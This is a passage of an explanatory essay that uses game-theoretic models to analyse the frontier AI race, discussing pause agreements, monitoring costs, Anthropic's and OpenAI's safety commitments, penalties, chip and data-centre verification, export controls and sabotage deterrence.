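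In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both countries pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly breaks the pause and its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does respond in time, both race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. But as the follower needs less time to catch up, maintaining that chance requires more frequent findings, which cost more. Neither country will pay more for them than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing.

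| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile just before month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until about month 32, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

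Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The example also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower's cheating would be much less of a threat. A more secure general point is that the time to respond to a breakout can shrink while the visible gap in capability between two countries stays the same.

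A threat to restart also has to be credible. In Gan's more dangerous scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters a follower that knows this. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive.

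### Which way the assumptions lean

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count a disaster only as lost profit, which makes racing look more attractive than it would to anyone who cares about the public. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would pace more readily if they also counted social losses. Suppose a firm gave the harm to others ten times the weight of losing its own business, and that this harm grew in line with its profits. The lower cutoff in the worked example would then fall from 0.5 to about 0.045, or from 5% a year to less than 0.5%. The model also favours racing by treating development as free, when real training runs are expensive.

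The assumption that both firms know the hazard biases the result in the opposite direction. If one firm puts the hazard at 0.8 and the other at 0.3, the more optimistic firm decides the outcome, because it will not keep to permanent pacing. Uncertainty within a single firm can have a similar effect. A firm that considers hazards of 0.3 and 1.3 equally likely has an expected hazard of 0.8, but it values permanent racing as if the hazard were only about 0.71, because the extra years of growing profits if the hazard is low outweigh the earlier disaster if it is high.

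Nobody in the model can speed up or slow down safety research, and this could bias the result either way. If the firms agreed to spend more on safety while they paced, g would rise and pacing would be easier to sustain. Similarly, Gan estimates that a pause agreement lasts until about month 25 instead of month 19 if the two countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it. Without such a commitment, each firm would be tempted to leave the work to its rival, since the threshold protects both. But safety researchers may need to study the newest models, in which case slower development would reduce g.

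Modeling the race with only two firms probably makes pacing look easier than it is. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that when more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed and less on safety, which raises the risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in its worked cases, where adding labs raises the total risk even if each lab devotes a smaller share of its computing power to research. The number of firms may matter less under perfect observation. Fudenberg and Koh note in their earlier paper that, in that case, their limit on how far firms go before stopping also applies to more than two firms.

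Leaving out new entrants introduces the same bias. A newcomer would start behind and have good reason to race until it caught up, as followers do even under the pacing plan. It might then agree to pace, but it would take some of the incumbents' profits and give them another company to monitor. As the cost of training a given model falls, there could be many newcomers.

The most important assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model may be that the race has no finish line. A firm that cheats gets a permanent advantage in profits, but its rival stays in business and can respond. If a hidden lead could produce a decisive system first, there might be no rival left to respond, and the longest tolerable lag would be shorter than their formula implies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* illustrates how much a prize can matter. In its main example, three competing labs finish the final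 stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance. Removing the contest for the prize, before changing anything else, closes more than nine-tenths of the gap in risk.

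## Asking whether the leaders accept rules they could change

In most of the models so far, the players cannot change the payoffs. Critics of the technology leaders often accept the rest of such a model but reject this assumption, saying that the leaders help set the payoffs they treat as fixed. For example, a chief executive may be right that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival, but may also be paying lobbyists to defeat a law that would slow every rival down.

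### Prisoners, herders and fishers

The political economist Elinor Ostrom gave this objection its classic form in *Governing the Commons*, a book about how people share pastures, fisheries and water. Its first chapter, *Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom 1990), describes two herders who use the same meadow. Each earns 10 units of profit if both limit their herds, and nothing if neither does. If only one does, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both overgraze and earn nothing.

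Ostrom did not dispute the logic, but she thought it was dangerous to base policy on it, because people then took constraints that an analyst had assumed for convenience "on faith as being fixed in empirical settings". The prisoners in the famous story cannot change the district attorney's terms because "they are in jail", but herders can talk to each other and make a deal. If they paid an enforcer to fine each overgrazer slightly more than 1 unit, restraint would become each herder's best choice whatever the other did. Each would be 10 units better off than if both overgrazed, so they could afford an expensive enforcer.

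Her example in that chapter is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the early 1970s about 100 fishers were competing for the best spots there, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative spent more than ten years working out a better system. Each September the fishers draw lots for named locations. Until January, each fisher moves one location east every day, and after that one location west, so everyone gets a turn at the best places. Enforcing the rules takes little effort because anyone who sneaks into a good spot will meet the fisher whose turn it is. The fishers have settled the few violations at the coffeehouse. Ostrom also studied long-lasting irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, and a "competitive pumping race" for groundwater in California, where water users turned to lawsuits and negotiated settlements.

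Ostrom did not claim that people can always escape such traps, and her book includes failures. Dietz and Ostrom (2002) argued more cautiously in *The Drama of the Commons* that the tragedy depends on assumptions about people's motives and the rules they live under. In several ways AI developers are worse placed than the fishers of Alanya. They can hide what they are doing, they may not have ten years for trial and error, and one bad mistake could be irreversible, though there are far fewer of them. Ostrom's cases can't prove that AI leaders can change the rules, but they are a good reason to ask for evidence when a leader says that nobody can.

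### Three questions to ask about a speaker

The questions to ask about an actor are whether it can change a payoff parameter, what it would lose by doing so, and whether it has tried. An actor that can't change anything is in the prisoners' position. If it could change something while losing little and hasn't tried, the critics are right. A sincere attempt that failed would be better evidence for inevitability than any payoff table.

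The answers differ for a single firm, the leading firms together and a government.

| Actor | What it can change | What it cannot change | Cost to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | What it discloses, which safety methods it shares, which laws it supports | What rivals gain by racing, except by example or persuasion | Low for disclosure and advocacy, possibly ruinous for a long pause |
| Leading firms together | Common standards, shared inspectors, a joint pace | What newcomers and firms outside the agreement do | Slower growth, but no ground lost to each other |
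| A government | Tests, penalties and licences for developers on its territory | What foreign developers do, except by negotiation or pressure | Slower growth, and perhaps a smaller lead over other countries |

In the original prisoner's dilemma, a player who stops alone loses 1 point, but each player gains 2 if a rule makes both stop. Expecting rivals to carry on is therefore a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to oppose a law that would stop them too. The exception is when a rival is beyond the law's reach, which helps explain why China comes up so often.

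### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented case of a single firm changing its mind is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. From September 2023, the policy set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

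Reports such as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* got the main change right, but the old promise was weaker than it sounded because it always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from looser ones that it will tighten if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards already in place.

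Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "a collective action problem" as the reason for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

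Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause with little public benefit, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that none had. That pressure is a weakness of a promise to pause when the company that made it also does the measuring.

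The new policy still contains two conditional promises to delay highly capable models. Anthropic will delay if necessary while it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. A player in a stag hunt would make the second promise, which amounts to holding back if everyone else does. But one careless competitor cancels it. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when leaders most often say they have no choice.

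In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other cases. In the July version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in those cases. It has since used some of this freedom by delaying the start of training for its next model until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

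Anthropic and Karnofsky seem to have different games in mind. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain from joint restraint. Karnofsky denies that the race is a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the frontier would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also see a pause by the others as an opportunity, since the payoff for defecting alone (T) is higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R). The race would not be a prisoner's dilemma if these companies preferred it even to a pause by everyone, which would make it a deadlock. Somebody would then have to impose a binding rule on the companies, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they have a reason to want one.

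### Is one firm too small to matter?

Anthropic could not have stopped the race by pausing on its own, and its critics mostly accept this. The disagreement is over whether a pause could have changed what others did. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible warning of danger and might have spurred action. Karnofsky expected people to dismiss it as crying wolf. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause based on such inconclusive evidence would probably have persuaded few people.

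A company with Anthropic's money and audience can, however, influence the political climate. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that political will is "not a totally exogenous oh-well thing" and argued that developers should help create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Another replied that publishing the risks and inviting outside reviewers was already a way to build support for regulation. Karnofsky himself wrote, "We can't leave this up to the companies." Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real, but they think the company should have pushed harder for regulation if it believed its own argument.

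A single firm therefore has a good excuse for not pausing alone and a much weaker one for not campaigning.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety.

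A promise like this could change the payoffs if rivals believed it. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a runner-up that joined the leader would remove the pressure on the leader to cut safety. If the runner-up also got a share of the joint project, it would lose less by giving up the race.

But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise would never apply while OpenAI was ahead, and the same Charter committed the company to staying at the cutting edge. A rival could hardly rely on the promise when deciding how much to spend on safety.

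OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 did not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026), although the Charter was still online in June. The company had also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to Gioino's (2026) *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Leaving the promise to step aside out of newer documents makes it harder for rivals to believe, though these edits don't prove that OpenAI became less careful.

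### The race to the top

Amodei argues that one firm can improve its rivals' behaviour without a law or an agreement, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

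The race to the top works by changing payoffs. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 1% of its revenue, but lacking it when rivals have it costs 3% of revenue through lost recruits and customers. Once one company has adopted the safeguard and become known for it, the others do better by copying it, and none gains by dropping it later. If a pause cost 40% of revenue, the penalty for not pausing would have to exceed 40%, more than thirteen times the penalty for lacking the safeguard. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the race to the top should spread cheap practices that outsiders can see and do little to slow development.

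The record so far fits this prediction. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have since made rules that build on them. Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause, because governments were also asking companies for safety policies at the time. Karnofsky saw nothing close to a law requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause, but found that policymakers cared enormously about which safety practices were possible without slowing the industry down.

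The evidence about recruits is thinner. It consists of Amodei's own account, which names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them.

Companies can also copy a competitor that weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to do so, without adopting the detailed risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic cannot.

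Anthropic's good influence also has to outweigh the acceleration that Amodei admits comes with being ahead. Under the earlier assumption, each month of delay lowers the chance of losing control by one percentage point. If Anthropic's position at the front brings a decisive system forward by four months, its influence must lower that chance by more than four points to reduce the total risk. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei says Anthropic's record supports the strategy and that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. This is evidence that the company will make sacrifices, but the total risk could still have risen.

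He also notes that the race to the top works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Anthropic could therefore keep some of its influence while following closely behind another developer. To justify leading, it would have to show that the extra influence is worth the time everyone loses.

### What the leading firms did together

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. Sharing research can speed up safety progress, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

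But the Forum did not limit how fast its members developed AI, and the companies announced no other agreement to do so before September 2026. Their safety frameworks were the closest thing to a common standard, but each company wrote its own and could revise it. The companies had some excuse, since newcomers and Chinese developers could have stayed outside any deal, and an agreement among competitors to slow down might have broken competition law. But the companies could have publicly asked governments for permission to make such an agreement.

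### Governments and the appeal to China

Governments have the most power over the payoffs, and in 2025 the American federal government used that power mainly to encourage racing. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", made global dominance in AI its main goal and called for removing barriers to development, according to Arbel and Tokson.

The same appeal to China appeared in the debate over a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The head of a technology trade organisation called the moratorium "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that different rules in each state would slow the country down, and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Trade groups speak for many members, so these statements do not show what any one company wanted.

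There is a reasonable case for one federal standard instead of fifty state laws. But a moratorium on state laws without a federal standard would remove rules without replacing them. The fear of losing ground to China is a reason to oppose a state law only if the law would slow companies enough to matter, and a requirement to publish a safety plan would hardly slow them. Arbel and Tokson argue that race policy can give companies that neglect safety "a convenient alibi".

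Anthropic supported some of the state laws that others wanted to block. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such laws could shorten the lag before rivals learn of a company's progress, provided the laws cover unreleased systems.

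Amodei said Anthropic had not asked for more because the form of the risks was still unclear, and early laws might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. By June he thought the risks had become clear. He proposed requiring outside testing of the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and letting the government block unsafe releases. That power would lower T, because a company that raced ahead carelessly might not be able to sell the result. It would have less effect on a model that a company used only internally to speed up its research.

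By August 2026, several states had begun to change the rules, but the federal government had done much less. Amodei welcomed an executive order from President Trump as an incremental step towards a greater role for government in AI.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Leaders may also affect the race by saying nobody can stop it. Arbel and Tokson say the idea of an AI race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. When one country speeds up to protect itself, the other sees a threat and speeds up too, and each can then cite the other as proof that the race is real.

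Talk alone can start a race in some games but not in others. In the stag hunt at the start, holding back was the better choice only for a side that was more than 50% sure the other would hold back too. Suppose each side is 60% sure, so both hold back. If speeches lower both estimates to 40%, both will race, although no payoff has changed. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would make no difference. So critics who accuse leaders of talking the world into a race are assuming that mutual restraint could otherwise be stable.

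Talk can also change the payoffs indirectly, by changing policy. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that AI companies describe China as a threat partly because doing so is one of the few ways to win both American parties' support for government spending. In 2024 Altman warned in the Washington Post that a Chinese lead would bring spying and new cyberweapons, and called for huge investment in infrastructure. Chinese leaders can also read such warnings. Werner points out that if they believed falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they would have reason to catch up faster or to disrupt American development.

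There is little evidence that words had this effect. The Chinese responses that Werner describes include limits on exports of chipmaking materials and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. Both came after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, so China may have been reacting to the restrictions rather than the words. It also had its own reasons to want a chip industry.

A leader who honestly expects China to race should be free to say so. But saying that China will not stop suggests that negotiating is pointless, whereas saying that it will not stop unless it can check that we have stopped identifies something to negotiate about.

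### Rules that protect the companies asking for them

Calls for regulation can also benefit the companies that make them. Werner notes that AI companies court policymakers and favour particular rules, which can strengthen established firms. A large company can afford lawyers, testing and strong security more easily than a newcomer.

A rule can be useful even if it serves the interests of the company proposing it. If more competitors mean more risk, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, a rule that discouraged new entrants might reduce the danger, though it would probably also raise incumbents' profits and concentrate power. A more informative question is whether the rule would slow down the company that proposes it. Amodei's June proposal applies only above a threshold of computing power, which spares small developers, and it would let the government block Anthropic's own releases. By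 contrast, a licence that existing developers received automatically would keep newcomers out without slowing the leading developers.

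## Choosing a payoff to change and working out how far it must move

Anyone proposing a way to slow the AI race should be able to name the payoff it would change and estimate how far that payoff has to move. The model by Abraham and colleagues allows a rough estimate. In the earlier example, coming first is worth 10 (A), coming second is worth 2 (B), a country that paces alone still has a 30% chance of coming first (x), and the danger from racing lowers each country's payoff by 1 (c). A country that races alone gains 1.6 and loses 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

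Changing any one of three quantities far enough turns the game into a stag hunt.

| Change | Gain from racing alone | Cost of the danger | Game | Smallest change that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |
| Sharing benefits raises B from 2 to 6 | 0.8 | 1 | Stag hunt | B above 5 |
| Speed limits raise x from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | Stag hunt | x above 0.375 |
| Both countries recognise that c is 2 | 1.6 | 2 | Stag hunt | c above 1.6 |

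After any of the three changes, a country should still pace only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. To lower that figure to 50%, B would have to rise to 7.5, x to about 0.44, or c to 3.2. Both countries racing also remains an equilibrium, however high c rises, unless second place becomes as good as first or racing stops bringing any advantage in speed.

### How large a penalty has to be

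A large enough penalty on any country that races, whatever the other does, can remove the bad equilibrium in which both race. Racing against a pacing rival is worth 0.6 more than pacing, so a penalty above 0.6 makes both countries pacing an equilibrium. Racing against a racing rival is worth 1.6 more than pacing, since the danger exists either way, so a penalty above 1.6 makes pacing the best choice whatever the rival does.

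A country that escapes detection avoids the penalty, so the penalty has to be larger if detection is uncertain. With a penalty of 4, the chance of detection must exceed 15% to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, and 40% to make pacing dominant.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Game | How sure a country must be of its rival before pacing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Pacing never pays |
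| 16% | 0.64 | Stag hunt | More than 96% |
| 20% | 0.8 | Stag hunt | More than 80% |
| 30% | 1.2 | Stag hunt | More than 40% |
| 45% | 1.8 | Harmony | It need not trust its rival |

Making restraint stable takes a much smaller change in payoffs than making it dominant. But with a 16% chance of detection, two countries that are already racing would probably continue, because neither could be 96% sure that the other would show restraint. Policymakers who can achieve only the smaller change also need a way to get both countries to slow down together.

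Each measure can be smaller if several are combined. If sharing raised B to 6, a penalty above 0.8 would make pacing dominant. With a penalty of 4, the inspectors would then need only a 20% chance of detection instead of 40%.

These figures are examples, not estimates. A penalty of 0.6 is 6% of the winner's prize, so if coming first were worth $10 trillion to a country, the penalty would have to be equivalent to losing at least $600 billion.

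### Fines, licences and liability

Governments can already penalise companies on their own territory. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which it might be willing to pay for a lasting lead.

A government can hurt a company much more by withholding a licence, because the company then can't train or sell a model at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four include official approval before a training run. Two would require a licence for runs above 10^25 calculations and ban runs above 10^27. Licensing also delays harmless products and, like many rules that established firms favour, makes it harder for newcomers to enter the market.

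Liability makes developers pay for harm to other people after it happens, which adds some of that harm to their own payoffs. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $5 billion. Compulsory insurance, which the United States has required of nuclear power plants since 1957, would help with smaller disasters, but no court could award damages if an AI system killed everyone.

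None of these penalties applies to a foreign rival. If only one country fines its developers enough to make them pace, the rival's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma is still to race. The country with the fine then gets 3.4 instead of the 5 it would have received in a race, so its government would be under pressure to repeal the law. The same fine could succeed in a stag hunt, where a rival that saw it working would prefer to pace too.

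### Checking chips and data centres

Countries can penalise a violation only if they can detect it. Most plans for detection rely on tracking the specialised chips that AI developers use, because chips are easier to count than ideas. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: keeping track of new chips, checking what known chips are doing, and finding hidden ones.

Tracking new chips is practical because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments could therefore require these firms to report where every new AI chip goes.

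Inspectors could check known chips by visiting data centres, installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring electricity and network traffic, and rerunning some of the work a developer has declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, although it takes many people and isn't continuous. The most demanding audits, which would include destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

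Another method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test such tools before an international agreement depends on them.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let inspectors insist on switching off a chip if they could not tell what it was doing. It also allows for chips that an international body could disable remotely. Remote disabling would be a powerful penalty, but governments might hesitate to let outsiders switch off computers their economies depend on.

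Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten measure their size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and has cooling equipment that satellites can recognise. A site of 1,000 has cooling much like a hospital's, and a site of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below.

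Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be hard to hide. Public records link about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but around a million would remain untraced.

A race that needed enormous data centres would therefore be fairly easy to detect, and a 40% chance of catching it seems plausible. Detection will become harder if better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with a few thousand chips. The parties to an agreement could lower the number of chips that counts as dangerous, but inspectors would then have to find sites that look like ordinary buildings.

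Deterring a violation also takes much less monitoring than preventing one. In Gan's example, enough monitoring to deter cheating would still let a country that cheats anyway succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times as much as either country would be willing to pay for. If one successful violation could be catastrophic, deterrence alone may not be enough.

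Inspections can also reveal military or commercial secrets. Gan cites an argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Finally, detection is useless unless someone responds, a step Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

### Sharing the prize

Countries could reduce the temptation to race by agreeing in advance that the winner will share the benefits. In the example, raising B alone to 6 requires an extra 4 from somewhere. But if the winner hands over part of its prize, A falls as B rises, and a transfer of just over 1.5 is enough. The winner would then keep about 8.5 and the other country would get about 3.5.

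The winner might break its promise, especially if it has become too powerful for anyone to force it to share. Suppose the countries agree to split everything evenly, so that each gets 6. The promise removes the temptation to race only if both think the winner is more than 37.5% likely to keep it. Handing over something before the race ends, such as access to current models or shares in the leading companies, would be more convincing.

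The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of such a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. That kind of help can also be used to make weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The problem is more severe with AI, since a model that helps design medicines might also help design weapons. Sharing the income or the medicines would be safer than sharing the model, but would leave the recipient more dependent on the winner.

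### Limiting the speed of AI research

A limit on automated AI research would reduce what a country gains by racing. In the example, x would only need to rise from 0.3 to 0.4, so that a country racing alone would win 60% of the time instead of 70%. A government might cap the computing power that developers use for research, or require researchers to work with an AI model several months old. Either rule would also delay useful inventions and be hard to enforce on models that companies use only internally.

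Gan simulates several limits that bind only the leading country while the follower races at full speed. Without any limit, the chance of a global catastrophe in this scenario is 80%.

| Rule for the leader | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race without limits | 80% |
| Slow down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |
| Use only older AI models for research | 87% |
| Spend 5% of computing power on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% |
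| Pause for a year but continue safety research | 29% |

The risk ceiling and the older-model rule would make the leader safer if it had no rival. They backfire here because they slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay over the whole period. A one-year pause by the leader alone works almost as well as a one-year pause by both countries, which would lower the risk to 27%. If the leader alone paused for longer, the follower would overtake it, but a two-year pause by both would lower the risk to 7%.

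These low figures depend on the strong assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced level can also end the danger from the other country's systems. If it can't, the risk after a two-year mutual pause is still 79%.

The laggard might also race harder because the frontrunner has slowed down. In one case of the model by Roussel and colleagues, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both countries race or both pause. If the frontrunner races, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 3% to 12%, a gain of 9 percentage points. If the frontrunner pauses, racing raises it from 12% to 38%, a gain of 26 points. A law that binds only the frontrunner therefore almost triples how much racing improves the laggard's chance of winning, and can leave a careless developer in front.

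### Evidence of danger and safety research

Warnings take little effort compared with treaties, and in the example they could turn the game into a stag hunt without any new law. Companies can publish the results of dangerous experiments, and government institutes can repeat the experiments. Abraham and colleagues point to nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention, where rivals accepted limits after recognising a shared danger.

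A warning can also make coming first look more valuable. If a company shows that its model can break into almost any computer, officials may conclude that the model is dangerous, or that they need it before anyone else has it. Suppose the demonstration raises c from 1 to 2, but also raises the value of coming first from 10 to 15. The gain from racing alone then rises to 2.6, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, with more at stake.

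Persuading only one country doesn't end the race, but that country could pay the other to pace. Suppose the worried country expects a loss of 3 from racing and its rival expects a loss of only 1. If the worried country pays the rival 0.7 for as long as it paces, the rival gets 6.7 by pacing and 6.6 by racing alone. The worried country keeps 5.3, compared with 3 if both race or 4.6 if it races alone. But such payments would give countries a reason to pretend not to be worried.

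Faster safety research reduces the harm from a race but can make racing more tempting. If new methods cut c from 1 to 0.5, each country does better in a race than it did before. But a country now gains 1.1 instead of 0.6 by racing alone, so stopping it takes a larger penalty. Safety research is still worthwhile, since it may prevent a catastrophe if restraint fails, but this is a reason not to count on it to end a race.

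The result changes if an agreement requires both countries to do safety research during the pause. Gan assumes that the follower would otherwise do less than the leader. If the follower matched the leader's safety work during a three-year mutual pause, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%. In the model, a country that broke the agreement would go back to its weaker program, so the safety work makes cooperation more valuable without making cheating safer. In reality, a country that cheated would keep what it had already learned.

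### Export controls

Export controls are the most familiar attempt to change the AI race, and the United States can use them without China's consent. By limiting sales of advanced chips, it hopes to slow Chinese developers and give its own more time. It loosened this policy in January 2026, when it began case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such applications (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026).

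Easing the rule did not immediately send more chips to China. In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s there (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). David Sacks had already said that China was rejecting the chips. Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies may have been getting around the controls. Quartz (2026) described concerns that they had obtained more advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

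Even effective controls might delay a follower only slightly. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, adds 1.3 months. Halving the speed at which the leader's ideas reach the follower adds 2.9 months, so better security at AI companies could matter more than chip controls. If the leader used all the extra time to pause, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 29% to 24% with the chip controls and to 18% with the better security.

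But security also has a drawback. Theft makes winning less valuable, so better security gives a careful leader more time but also increases what a reckless leader gains by winning.

A wider lead doesn't always make restraint easier. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equally matched countries could agree to pause if they considered losing control twice as bad as winning is good. If export controls gave one of them a clear lead, the country behind would race whatever the other did. Only a much greater fear of losing control would then make both pause.

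China has already responded with export limits of its own, and it might also see the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind. That would make losing the race look worse and an agreement harder to reach. The controls might be less provocative if the United States offered to lift them in exchange for inspections, because they would be part of a bargain and not just a way to win.

### Threatening sabotage

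A country can also punish a rival by damaging its AI project, which requires no treaty or court. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed using this threat to create stability. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

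Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree with Katzke and Futerman that rivals have a reason to stop a superintelligence project whether or not its owner could control it. They think rivals also have the means, because data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of chips is easy to disrupt. A country that expects sabotage therefore has less reason to start such a project.

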